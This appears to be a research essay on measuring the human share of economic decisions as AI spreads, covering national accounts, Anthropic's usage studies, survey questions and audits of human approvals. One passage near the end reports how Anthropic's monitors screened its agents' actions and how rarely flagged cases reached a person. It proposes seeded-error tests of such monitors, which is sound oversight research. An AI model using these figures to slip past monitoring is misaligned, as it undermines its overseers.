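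If the grocer's own staff build the system, no sale takes place. In another of BEA's examples, a telephone company develops an AI customer service program in-house. Accountants value the research at $50 and the software at $50, and record both as investments the company made for itself.

AI may also be bundled with another product. If the maker of the grocer's existing stock-control software adds AI ordering at no extra charge, the grocer's payments stay the same while many of its decisions move to a machine. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, point to AI features in Microsoft Office, Adobe Acrobat and search engines, whose use mostly isn't recorded as an input to any industry. Free versions leave no payment to record, and fewer than one in twenty of ChatGPT's weekly users paid for it in May 2025. Physical machines cause the same problem, because accountants record a farmer's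 purchase of a self-driving tractor simply as a tractor.

Finally, the supplier may be foreign. According to *2017 BEA Benchmark I-O Tables Incorporated*, the data company IMPLAN's only source for US trade in individual services is the benchmark published every five years, so a surge in imported AI could take years to appear in its figures. The supplier's country can also be unclear. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* points out that US cloud companies run data centers all over the world, and that outsiders can't tell how payments between these companies' subsidiaries affect where the revenue appears.

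Even perfect spending data would miss part of the change. Coyle and Poquiz compare AI with the steam engine. Input-output tables from the Industrial Revolution, had anyone compiled them, would have shown businesses buying more steam engines and producing more cotton, but not the rise of the factory. To see that, an economist would have needed to count factories and urban textile workers. For AI, the missing measure is the share of decisions that people still make.

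### Estimating AI use by industry

In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (2026), BEA economists Tina Highfill and Jon Samuels had no data on spending, so they used four Census Bureau surveys that asked businesses whether they used AI. They counted any positive answer as use, even if a company had only tested AI, and counted "don't know" as no use. They then ranked 19 sectors and called the top quarter AI-intensive.

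By this measure, 3.4 percent of companies used AI in 2018, 5.2 percent in 2022 and 4.4 percent in 2023. The apparent drop in 2023 may come from a change in the survey and the question it asked. The share of companies that did not know whether they used AI rose from 6.7 percent in 2018 to 24.6 percent in 2022, almost five times the share that used it that year. Coyle and Poquiz compare two British surveys from 2023 and 2024, each of which found about 20 percent of firms using or testing AI. The gap between the countries seems too large to be explained by differences in actual use alone.

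Highfill and Samuels then tested whether AI-intensive industries had changed course after 2021, using the equation

y_it = α_i + γ_t + β(D_s × Post_t) + ε_it

Here y is an outcome, such as productivity growth, for industry i in year t. α_i allows for lasting differences between industries, γ_t for events that affect all of them in the same year, and ε_it for everything else. D_s is 1 for AI-intensive sectors, and Post_t is 1 for 2022 and 2023. The number of interest, β, is the extra change in AI-intensive industries in those two years.

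The February paper's main version ranked sectors by AI use in 2022. An alternative version ranked them by use in 2018 to focus on early adopters.

| Extra change in AI-intensive industries, in percentage points a year | Ranked by use in 2022 | Ranked by use in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | +2.1 | +0.9 (not significant) |
| Contribution of labor to output growth | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| Contribution of intermediate inputs to output growth | −1.6 | −1.0 (not significant) |

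Productivity here means the output growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of labor, capital and intermediate inputs. Both versions suggest that AI-intensive industries economized on labor, but the productivity result holds only in the first.

Four of the five AI-intensive sectors are the same in the 2018 and 2022 rankings: information, real estate, professional services and company management. The fifth is finance in the 2018 ranking and education in the 2022 ranking. A finding that depends on whether finance or education counts as AI-intensive is fragile, and Highfill and Samuels call their results preliminary.

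In an April follow-up, *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) found that prices rose about 2 percentage points a year more slowly in AI-intensive industries than in others. Labor and materials prices also contributed less to price increases in the AI-intensive industries. This time, the 2018 ranking produced broadly the same result. Neither paper establishes that AI was the cause, and two years of data so soon after the pandemic provide limited evidence.

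The papers report that in AI-intensive industries, purchased services contributed less to growth and the share of costs going to materials rose. If AI caused those shifts, it is changing the entries in A, and a table based on 2017 purchasing patterns would not reflect the changes.

The ranking could help show where to look first when measuring the human share of decisions. Like other measures of adoption, it doesn't distinguish light users from heavy ones, so it can't supply a number for the calculation. Highfill and Samuels concluded in April that statisticians need figures for each industry's spending on AI.

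### New rules and a first estimate of AI GDP

The System of National Accounts (SNA) is the international rulebook for GDP and related statistics. Its 2008 edition never mentions AI, but Coyle and Poquiz report that the 2025 edition treats it as a distinct type of software. This follows the working group's guidance note, which proposed that countries publish their total investment in software and then an "of which" line showing the part that was AI.

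The note also recommends recording the cost of producing training data under a new asset class for data, to avoid counting it twice. Payments for data that an AI uses while running, such as a weather feed for a self-driving tractor, would count as intermediate inputs.

The new line will help identify AI that companies buy outright or build themselves, but not AI built into other products, such as tractors. It also won't separate AI subscriptions from other services, because subscriptions aren't investment. Separating them requires new product categories, which the note also recommends. The note is more tentative about giving AI its own industry category, since much of the development takes place inside existing software companies.

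The new rules will take time to adopt. The OECD's 2025 tables still follow the 2008 rules, and the OECD notes that there is still no standard definition of investment in AI. *Advancing the Measurement of Investments in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an OECD working paper, estimates this investment for EU countries by multiplying existing investment figures by an AI fraction, which it estimates from patents, university programs and workforce statistics. A similar method could split an input-output row, although patents are better evidence of who invents AI than of who buys it.

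In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate the size of the whole US AI sector. They imagine that all AI activity takes place on an island, which imports electricity and human labor and exports AI services. The island's GDP is the value of what it produces minus the value of its imports.

They start with the electricity that AI data centers use. They use the mix of chips to work out how many hours of computing that power supports, then multiply by rental prices to get $219 billion of computing in 2025. Because they lack data, they assume that half of this computing goes to training and research and half to running models for users, and that AI services sell for 1.5 times the cost of the computing behind them.

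| Component of US AI GDP, 2025 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Training and research | +109.6 |
| AI services | +164.4 |
| Electricity | −11.9 |
| Labor for AI services | −11.0 |
| Data center labor | −0.4 |
| AI GDP | 250.7 |

The total is about the same as the annual revenue of US passenger airlines. It doesn't depend much on the even split. If 70 percent of computing went to serving users, the same method would give about $268 billion. The markup makes more difference. If services sold for twice the cost of computing, the total would rise to about $306 billion.

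In 2025, AI GDP grew by about 145 percent in dollar terms, but by more than 2,600 percent when adjusted for quality. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that the price of AI output of a given quality falls by 94 percent a year. They measure quality mainly by benchmark scores and acknowledge that the link between these scores and economic value is uncertain. Neither growth rate can stand in for the number of decisions that AI makes. A better model may choose better strawberries to buy, for example, but the improvement doesn't by itself lead it to place more orders.

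The estimate also has no breakdown by customer, but it could still be used to check survey data. If American businesses reported spending $400 billion on AI services in 2025, someone would have to explain why that was more than twice the estimated $164 billion.

### Putting capital back into the calculation

Counting investment as final demand makes sense for GDP, but in an input-output table it breaks the chain that connects a product to the machines behind it. When a warehouse buys a robot, the table treats the robot as a finished product with no further role. The decisions made while producing it, such as which motors to order, then drop out of every product the robot later helps to deliver. (Choices that the robot makes at work are a separate matter and belong to the warehouse's own h.)

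The repair is to treat capital as an input that businesses use up gradually. Let K be a matrix with the same rows and columns as A, in which each entry is the value of one industry's products that another industry uses up as capital per dollar of output. The Leontief inverse then becomes

L = (I − A − K)⁻¹

In the invented economy, logistics firms spend 20 cents of every dollar of output on digital services. Suppose all of this spending is on software subscriptions, and the firms replace half of it with software they own.

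1. They own $250 worth of software, which lasts five years, so they use up $50 of it a year.
2. Their output is $500 a year, so the entry in K is 50 / 500, or 10 cents per dollar.
3. Their remaining subscriptions cost 10 cents per dollar, so the entry in A falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

The same software does the same work as before, but the standard calculation changes.

| | Digital services behind $1 of groceries | Weighted decisions | Of which human | Human share |
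|---|---|---|---|---|
| All subscriptions | $0.20 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 62.5% |
| Half owned, using A alone | $0.15 | 7.5 | 4.9 | 65.3% |
| Half owned, using A and K | $0.20 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 62.5% |

With A alone, a change in contracts raises the human share of groceries by almost three points. Adding K removes this error. The analyst must also subtract the $50 of replacement software from final demand to avoid counting the same decisions twice. If the firms bought $80 of software in a year and used up $50, only the other $30 would stay in final demand, as investment.

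The table also needs K to handle AI subscriptions, because an AI company's own models are capital. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that training and research account for 40 percent of the AI sector's output in 2025. Without K, the table would attribute the decisions behind that 40 percent to investment rather than to the AI's customers.

The result depends on how long a model lasts. If the $250 of software became obsolete after two years instead of five, logistics firms would use up 25 cents of it per dollar of output, and the human share of groceries would be 58.9 percent. Accountants have little experience estimating how long models last. The working group suggests that AI may lose value differently from other software because it can improve with use. A model may also become obsolete within months when a better one appears.

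A second problem is that older equipment embodies older decisions. People probably made a larger share of the decisions behind a robot built in 2021 than behind one built in 2026. Applying the manufacturer's 2026 human share to the older robot would understate its human part, so the analyst should ideally use the share from the year it was built.

The data for K are scattered across sources. The OECD's first input-output publication, in 1995, included investment matrices for ten countries, according to Wyckoff (2017). The OECD's current tables record only how much each country invests in each industry's products, not which industries use them. For the United States, BEA (2026) describes an account that covers nine types of capital in each of 63 industries up to 2024. Software is one type, but the account doesn't separate AI from other software. The account measures how capital contributes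 to growth, so the builder would need other data to work out how many dollars of capital each industry used up and who made that capital.

### What to collect

The production side of the measure needs about ten kinds of data. They are grouped below by a judgment of what each would take to collect, which will vary by country.

| Data | What it would take |
|---|---|
| Each industry's purchases from every other industry | Exists |
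| Imports by industry | Exists, but with old detail on services |
| Capital used by each industry | Exists in part, without a figure for AI |
| Share of firms using AI | Exists for 19 US sectors |
| AI spending by industry, split into subscriptions, purchases and in-house work | New questions in existing surveys |
| Country of the AI supplier | New questions in existing surveys |
| How long firms keep the models and robots they buy | New questions in existing surveys |
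| AI companies' sales by customer industry and country | Company cooperation or new legal powers |
| Use of AI that comes bundled with other products | Company cooperation or new legal powers |
| Transactions between individual firms | New legal powers where no such records exist |

Statisticians have already tried some of the survey questions. In a 2019 National Science Foundation survey, 2,590 American companies reported spending on AI research. In another survey, about 0.5 percent of firms reported selling AI technology. But Highfill and colleagues note that neither survey has consistently repeated its AI question.

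Highfill and Samuels recommend more industry detail and the same wording every year. They also suggest that surveys might remove the "don't know" option, as one did for 2021. That seems unwise, because 95 percent of companies in that survey answered that they did not use AI, and many of them probably didn't know. When a quarter of businesses can't tell whether they use AI, statisticians should publish that figure.

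Businesses can't report what they don't know, so some figures have to come from the companies that sell AI. Coyle and Poquiz expect that the major AI companies could provide data on types of use. The big cloud providers, however, do not formally separate AI revenue from the rest. A voluntary agreement is practical because a few large companies could cover much of the market, but any of them could withdraw if its figures became embarrassing. A legal duty to report would be more reliable but would probably take much longer to obtain.

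Firm-level transaction data are the hardest to get in the United States because it has no value-added tax, and so no ready-made record of invoices between businesses. A first version of the measure can omit these data, but it would be much harder to build without data on AI spending by industry. An agency that can add only one question should ask about AI spending.

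## Measuring the human share of decisions in each industry

Spending data can show where AI enters the economy, but the formula also requires h, the human share of each industry's own decisions. A statistician could look for h in three places.

| Source | What it shows well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Logs kept by AI agents | Who made each choice, in detail | Work done without the agent, and checks made outside it |
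| Surveys of businesses | Every kind of firm, with or without AI | Whatever respondents don't know or won't admit |
| Audits | Whether a person's approval changes anything | Most firms, because each audit takes a lot of work |

Nobody has yet combined all three for any industry. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, and they mostly describe people writing software.

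### Who decides in a coding session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) probably comes closer to measuring the human share of decisions than any other published work. It covers about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026.

1. An AI model read each session and listed the meaningful decisions in it.
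2. It sorted them into planning decisions, about what to do, and execution decisions, about how to do it. Planning includes choosing an approach and settling what counts as finished. Execution includes choosing which files to change and which commands to run.
3. It attributed each decision to the person or to Claude. Every session therefore got two percentages, the person's share of the planning and the person's share of the execution.

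On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions.

The number of actions Claude took after each instruction gives some support to these labels, because it is counted from the structure of the session rather than judged by a model. Claude took about eight actions per instruction when people made more than 80 percent of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80 percent of the planning decisions.

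Counting actions would be much simpler than classifying decisions, but it would be a poor substitute. A novice's instruction set off about five actions, and an expert's about 12. An accountant who tells Claude exactly which rules a script must enforce can leave it many actions to carry out and still have made the important decisions.

### Turning two percentages into one

The input-output calculation needs a single h for each industry. If p is the fraction of the total decision weight that belongs to planning, then

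h = 0.7p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.5p

| Planning's share of the weight (p) | Human share (h) |
|---|---|
| One-fifth | 30% |
| Half | 45% |
| Four-fifths | 60% |

The result can double without any change in the data. There is a good case for a high p, since only consequential decisions are supposed to count. Deciding whether to build a payment system is consequential, and naming a variable usually isn't. But execution decisions can be consequential too. An agent that runs the wrong command may delete a customer database, and customers may care more about how a company stores their passwords than about anything in the project plan.

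A researcher could estimate p by asking engineers what it would cost to reverse each decision in a few hundred sessions, then using those costs as weights. Until someone does, publishing both percentages would be better than choosing a value for p and reporting only h, which would hide that choice.

The averages also give every session the same weight, however many decisions it contains. For example, a person might make both planning decisions in one session and eight of 20 in another. Those shares, 100 and 40 percent, average 70 percent, but the person made only 10 of the 22 decisions, or 45 percent. If people leave more to Claude on bigger jobs, their share of all planning decisions is lower than 70 percent. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the total numbers of decisions made by people and by Claude.

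### A million tool calls

An earlier study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), looked beyond the company's own coding product. It randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from the public interface that other businesses use to connect their software to Claude. A tool call is one use of a tool by an agent, such as editing a file or sending an email. Claude judged each call from its context.

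About 73 percent of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 80 percent came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible.

The 73 percent does not measure the human share of decisions, because a person can count as "in the loop" for having typed a request 40 steps earlier. The labels also tend to overstate human involvement. When Anthropic checked a sample by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it labeled a case as having no human involved, but it sometimes found human involvement where there was none, for example because an agent was moderating a message that a person had written. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds.

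Only about 8,000 of the million calls are irreversible, but a measure of consequential decisions should give them more weight than most of the others. Knowing how often a person was involved in those 8,000 would be more useful than knowing the rate for the whole million.

People were less involved in complex tasks. Claude classified 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, as involving a person, compared with 67 percent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. One likely reason is that people don't want to approve hundreds of steps one at a time. If complex tasks also involve more money, counting calls overstates human involvement in the highest-stakes decisions.

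### Approvals and interruptions

Claude Code asks for permission before each action by default, but users can turn on automatic approval. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions did this about 20 percent of the time, while those with around 750 did it more than 40 percent of the time. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with around ten sessions.

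As people gain experience, they approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often, so the two measures lead to opposite conclusions about whether people are giving up control. Anthropic explains this as a shift from checking each step to watching for trouble. That seems plausible for software, where a failed test shows up quickly.

People also interrupt Claude for different reasons. They gave missing technical context or a correction in 32 percent of cases. Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 percent, and the person wanted to change the requirements in only 5 percent. A count of interruptions therefore includes some made out of impatience, which are not decisions about the product.

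Claude also stops on its own, and in 35 percent of those stops it offers the person a choice between approaches. This counts as choosing from an AI's shortlist on the scale of authorship set out earlier. Claude asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Part of the human share therefore depends on how a developer trains its model. If Anthropic trained Claude to ask half as many questions, h could fall at thousands of companies in the same week, even though none of them had decided to delegate more.

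### What the logs leave out

Both studies cover a single provider and mostly one kind of work. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls in the February sample, and no other field accounts for more than a few percent. Using 45 percent as the human share for hospitals or grocers would be a guess.

Claude assigns the labels, so it is judging how much Claude itself decided. Anthropic reports that its classifiers agree with a stronger reference model on the majority of sessions. Majority agreement is a weak standard, and two models can make the same mistake. Human readers can't easily check the labels, because many sessions are too long and complicated for people to label reliably.

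A 2026 pilot program shows that results can depend heavily on how a question is worded. Anthropic let three outside research groups each study roughly 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers saw only the resulting categories and percentages. Some questions that had worked well in tests on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, produced misleading categories when applied to Claude users' conversations.

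One of the groups, Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations, close to the 70 percent for planning. The agreement is mildly reassuring, although both numbers depend on Claude's reading of the conversations. The lab also found that in more than half of conversations, people handed over consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves.

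Then there is the work that nobody watches. The June study excludes sessions that run without a person, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. If unattended work carries a fraction u of the weight and people make none of its decisions, a human share of 45 percent becomes

h = 45% × (1 − u)

This gives 22.5 percent if half the weight is unattended and 9 percent if four-fifths is. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports that nearly eight in ten business interactions with Claude were automated. A person can still be waiting for the result of an automated interaction, so four-fifths is only an illustration, but the unattended share u is clearly not small.

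Logs can also understate the human share, because they leave out decisions people make without the agent. If an industry runs 30 percent of its decisions, by weight, through an agent, the human share of those decisions is 45 percent, and people make all the rest, then the industry's h is 0.3 × 45 + 0.7 × 100 = 83.5 percent.

No other major AI company appears to have published a comparable split between human and AI decisions. The closest figures come from single deployments, such as DashMart's, where software handles 90 percent of purchasing.

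### How much of its own research an AI company delegates

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* used a different method to estimate that Claude led 26 percent of the company's own AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how the company made the estimate.

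1. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents.
2. It organized them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level.
3. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI took part.
4. A separate Claude model graded the results on a scale proposed by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement through assistance, collaboration and AI leadership to full autonomy.

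AI "leads" a task when it can do most of the work from a high-level instruction while people supervise. None of the work had reached full autonomy, and more than 90 percent was at the collaboration level or above. Wheatley (2026) writes in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that when AI moves from collaborating to leading, it makes more consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take.

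The 26 percent is the share of work that AI leads. Converting it to h, the human share of decisions, requires a human share for every level of the scale, and nobody has measured those. As a guess, people might make 10 percent of the decisions in work that AI leads and 90 percent in work below the level of collaboration. With 64 percent of the work collaborative and 10 percent below that level, h is about 44 percent if people make half of the decisions in collaborative work, and about 56 percent if they make 70 percent of them. The widely quoted 26 percent therefore matters less to h than the human share of decisions in collaborative work, which makes up nearly two-thirds of the total.

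A scale with a few broad levels can also exaggerate the speed of change. A task that moves from just below the cutoff to just above it adds its full weight to the 26 percent, even if the people involved hardly notice a difference. Some of the jump since February may come from many tasks making this small move.

METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with much of the gain coming from AI's help. METR studied speed, not who makes decisions, so its estimate doesn't confirm the 26 percent. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October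 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A statistical agency would need the right to publish its results even if the company objected.

### Why business surveys disagree

Most businesses will never give researchers access to their logs, so an economy-wide figure has to rely on surveys. Existing surveys differ widely even on how many businesses use AI. The US Census Bureau's figure for the second quarter of 2026 was about 21 percent, while a survey of executives in four countries found 69 percent.

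Much of a gap like this can come from what each survey counts. The Census Bureau counts businesses, so a florist with two employees counts as much as a national chain. Surveys of executives tend to reach larger firms, and analysts often weight the answers by employment. A hypothetical economy of 100 firms shows how much this can matter.

| | Firms | Workers per firm | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
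| Small | 90 | 10 | 12 |
| Large | 10 | 240 | 9 |

Of the 100 firms, 21 use AI, and they employ 2,280 of the 3,300 workers, or 69 percent. Weighting alone could therefore produce the whole gap, though the wording of the question, the choice of countries and the person who answers probably explain part of it. For example, an executive may count a chatbot that three people in marketing use, while an office manager filling in a government form may not think of it as AI.

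Adoption rates, even if measured perfectly, would not show who makes the decisions. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, who reported using Claude in about 60 percent of their work. Most said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20 percent of their work.

### Questions that ask who decides

A better survey would ask about one kind of decision at a time and about a recent example that the respondent can look up. The following questions about stock orders are a draft, and no agency uses them.

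1. How much money did this business commit through stock orders last month?
2. Think of the most recent order above $1,000. How much was it for? Did a person choose the supplier and quantity unaided, did a person pick from options that software proposed, did a person approve the software's choice, or did the software choose alone?
3. If nobody had looked at that order, would it have gone out anyway?
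4. Of the last 20 orders that software proposed, how many did someone change or reject?
5. How long did someone spend on the most recent one before approving it?
6. Who can change the rules or goals that the software follows, and when did anyone last change them?
7. Did you answer from records, from memory, or by guessing?

The draft questions don't mention AI because respondents disagree about what it is, but a buyer usually knows whether the order quantity was already on the screen. Question 3 separates approvals that the system requires from optional vetoes. Question 6 identifies old rules written by people who left years ago. Every question should allow "don't know", because if a manager can't say who chose last week's order, that is important information about control.

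Question 2 asks about one order per business, so the analyst has to weight each answer by the money reported in question 1. Otherwise a corner shop's order for crisps would count as much as a chain's order for a thousand stores.

Employers can be wrong about their own processes, as the UK regulator found with hiring software. The survey should therefore go to two people in each large firm, an executive and someone who places the orders. If the executive reports that people choose most orders and the buyer reports approving whatever appears, the buyer is more likely to be right. The agency could also compare some answers with records, as Anthropic (2026) did when it linked a survey of its users to their usage data for its June Economic Index. This would show whether people who remember spending two minutes on each approval actually spend ten seconds.

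### Testing whether an approval means anything

Logs and surveys record a careful approval and one given without review as the same click. An auditor has three tests for telling them apart.

**Seeded errors.** The auditor plants recommendations that a competent reviewer should reject, such as an order for 400 boxes of strawberries in a store that sells 40, and counts how many the reviewer catches. The software blocks any planted order the reviewer approves. Airport security uses a similar method, adding images of fictional weapons to X-ray scans of real luggage.

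The auditor also has to count the good recommendations that the reviewer rejects, because someone who rejected one recommendation in ten at random would catch about 10 percent of the planted errors without reading anything. To correct for this, the auditor subtracts the fraction of good recommendations rejected (f) from the fraction of planted errors rejected (d). If a reviewer rejects 30 percent of the errors and 5 percent of the good recommendations, d − f is 25 percentage points.

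Chance can strongly affect the results of small tests. A reviewer who catches 12 of 40 errors has a measured catch rate of 30 percent, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 18 to 45 percent. A reviewer who catches none of 30 could still have a true rate of nearly 10 percent.

The errors also need to vary in difficulty, from an order for 400 boxes, which anyone paying attention would stop, to an order for 44, which hardly anyone would. Some planted orders should contain no mistake but go against what the manager wants, for instance by using a supplier the manager has asked to avoid. Those orders test whether the manager's wishes still affect the outcome, rather than how well someone spots mistakes.

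**Override rates.** Companies can easily count how often people change or reject a recommendation, but the number means little alone. If the AI makes errors at a rate e, the override rate is

r = e × d + (1 − e) × f

Two reviewers who never reject a correct AI recommendation can have the same override rate even if one is five times as likely to catch a given mistake. A reviewer who catches half the errors of an AI that is wrong 2 percent of the time overrides 1 percent of its recommendations. A reviewer who catches a tenth of the errors of an AI that is wrong 10 percent of the time also overrides 1 percent.

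Override rates will also tend to fall as AI improves. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which Claude's choice of the next step at difficult points in real research matched the human researcher's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent by April 2026. A reviewer who agrees with the AI more often will override it less, even when paying just as much attention. At Anthropic, people stepped in 5.4 times during an average Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. To outside observers, the drop could reflect well-placed trust or growing inattention, and planted errors would help to tell which.

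Short approval times can rule out a careful check. In the June study, Claude wrote an average of 2,400 words in each turn. At 240 words a minute, reading them takes ten minutes, so someone who accepts the result after 30 seconds has read at most a twentieth of it. That person may have run a test instead, which can be a better check than reading. Long times are weaker evidence, because the reviewer may have been away from the screen. Comparing times within one person's work is more informative. A reviewer who spends nine seconds on a routine order and nine seconds on one ten times the usual size is probably not looking at either.

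Similar tests apply when software does the checking. 박정환's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's figures, reports that monitors watched every action the company's agents took in August 2026. The agents made more than a billion decisions that month. IT之家 reports that the monitors blocked about one in 47,000, and that later checks flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which around 50 reached a person. A company can therefore monitor everything its agents do with almost no human review. The Korean summary suggests that outsiders would need to see how often the monitors catch known kinds of misbehavior, which amounts to a seeded-error test of the monitors.

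### A sampling plan for food stores

"Food and beverage stores" is one of the 71 industries in the US annual input-output tables, so an estimate of its h could be used directly in the calculation. A first round could cover only stock orders, since hiring and scheduling affect individuals and belong in the separate count.

1. Use the government's business register to divide the industry into large chains, smaller chains and independent stores.
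2. Include every large chain, along with random samples of perhaps 150 smaller chains and 300 independents.
3. Where firms keep order logs, draw orders at random, with a larger order having a proportionally larger chance of selection. This stops thousands of tiny orders from swamping the sample.
4. Send the survey to every firm in the sample, including those with logs, so that the agency can check the answers from one against the other.
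5. Plant errors at some of the firms where people approve the software's orders.

The results might look like this, though all the figures are invented. "Person chose" includes choices from a shortlist and standing rules that someone has reviewed within the past year.

| | Share of money at stake | Person chose | Person approved | Neither | Approvals really checked | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
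| Large chains | 60% | 10% | 50% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Smaller chains | 25% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| Independents | 15% | 90% | 5% | 5% | 60% | 93% |

The column for approvals really checked is d − f from the audits. This difference equals the fraction of approvals that were really checked if a genuine check always catches a planted error and a rubber stamp catches one only by luck. For large chains, the human share is therefore 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 20 percent. This is a generous estimate of the human share because it counts every approval that was really checked as fully human, even though the AI proposed the order.

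For the industry as a whole,

h = 0.60 × 20% + 0.25 × 60% + 0.15 × 93% = 41%

Without the audits, the agency would have had to treat every approval as a human decision, and h would have been 70 percent. If the agency had counted every store owner equally, as an adoption survey does, h would have been close to the independents' 93 percent. The agency can also calculate w from the answers to the first survey question by dividing the money at stake by the industry's output.

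Most of the audit work should go to the large chains, because their approvals cover 30 percent of the money at stake in the industry, compared with 10 percent for the smaller chains and less than 1 percent for the independents. With 1,000 planted errors, the large chains' 20 percent figure would have a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way, which would move the industry's h by less than one point. With only 50, the margin would be 11 points and h could move by more than three. Both margins would be wider if reviewers at the same chain behave alike, so planting a few errors at every chain is better than planting hundreds at one.

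Refusals could distort the estimate more than sampling error. If large chains with a fifth of the industry's money refused, the agency would know nothing about their human share, and h could be anywhere from 37 to 57 percent. The firms with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to refuse. A voluntary survey could test the questions, but the actual survey should probably be compulsory for large chains.

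## Designing the published indicator and stating its error

A statistical agency that has estimated the human share for most industries still has to decide which figures to publish and how much uncertainty to report with them. Most readers will remember one number, and some companies will want to influence it.

### Choosing the headline

A single national figure is the easiest to follow from year to year. The UK government's *Carbon footprint for the UK and England to 2022* (2025), for example, leads with one total for the country and then reports how much of it comes from imports. Errors from industry averages, like those for parcels and groceries, also tend to cancel out in a national total.

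The national figure can hide the collapse of human judgment in a small, essential industry. If electricity accounted for 2 percent of a country's decision weight, and people went from making 80 percent of the industry's decisions to none, the national figure would fall by only 1.6 points. A country with little foreign trade could calculate its national figure without an input-output table.

Figures by product group would show the change in electricity. The obvious groups are food, electricity, credit and health care, which people can't easily stop buying. Food is the best one to start with because most of the decisions behind it are purchases. In electricity, automatic controls were making many of the choices long before AI, so the figure would start low and mean little unless older software were reported separately. Many of the important decisions in credit and health care are about individuals,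 including refusals, so those groups would need a separate count of such decisions.

A table by production layer shows where in the supply chain people have stopped making decisions. An official could see from it that fully staffed shops depended on automated freight. But in the invented grocery example, the third layer contains only one of the eight weighted decisions, and that layer's human share comes entirely from an industry average.

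The agency can publish both national and product figures, because the product figures add up to the national figure when weighted by decisions. It could reasonably lead with the consumption-based national share, print the product groups directly below it, and put the layers in the data tables. Until the agency has measured most industries, it should publish only the food figure and label it experimental.

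### The share and the amount

The share can fall for two very different reasons. These are the weighted decisions behind a dollar of groceries:

| | By people | By machines | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 3 | 62.5% |
| Machines add two new decisions | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Machines take over one human decision | 4 | 4 | 50% |

In the second row, people decide as much as before, but software might have started rebooking delivery slots overnight, which nobody used to do. In the third row, people decide less. Printing the amount of human decision-making next to the share lets readers tell these cases apart.

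The amount needs more careful handling than the share because only the amount depends on the scale of w. The agency must therefore announce any change in its unit. If the weights are dollars at stake, inflation and population growth both raise the national amount even if each person decides no more than before, so the agency should report the amount per person and at constant prices.

### An index of women's empowerment

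A share of decisions leaves out other things people want to know about control, such as whether a manager could reverse an order or run the shop without the software. A single score could combine them all, as the Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index does for farming households. That index began as a monitoring tool for a US government food program, and by 2019 organizations had used it in 53 countries. *Development of the project-level Women’s Empowerment in Agriculture Index (pro-WEAI)* (Malapit, Quisumbing and colleagues, 2019) describes a version for individual aid projects.

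1. A survey rates each person as adequate or inadequate on 12 indicators, each with its own cutoff. For workload, the cutoff is 10.5 hours a day, counting half of any time spent minding children while doing something else.
2. Each indicator has a weight of 1/12. Anyone adequate in at least nine counts as empowered.
3. The main score is the fraction of women who are empowered, plus partial credit for the others. Among 11,513 women in Bangladesh, Burkina Faso and Mali, 16 percent were empowered, and the rest were adequate in 49 percent of the indicators on average. The score was therefore 0.16 + 0.84 × 0.49 = 0.57.
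4. A second score compares women with the men in their households. It came to 0.77 and has a weight of 10 percent, so the full index was 0.9 × 0.57 + 0.1 × 0.77 = 0.59.

The index can also be broken down to show how much each indicator contributes to the total shortfall. IFPRI, the food policy institute behind the index, multiplies the indicator's weight by the fraction of women who are both disempowered and inadequate in that indicator, then divides by the total shortfall. If 60 percent of the women were disempowered and overworked, workload would contribute (1/12 × 0.60) / 0.43, or about 12 percent. That is more than its 8 percent weight, so a project might start with workload.

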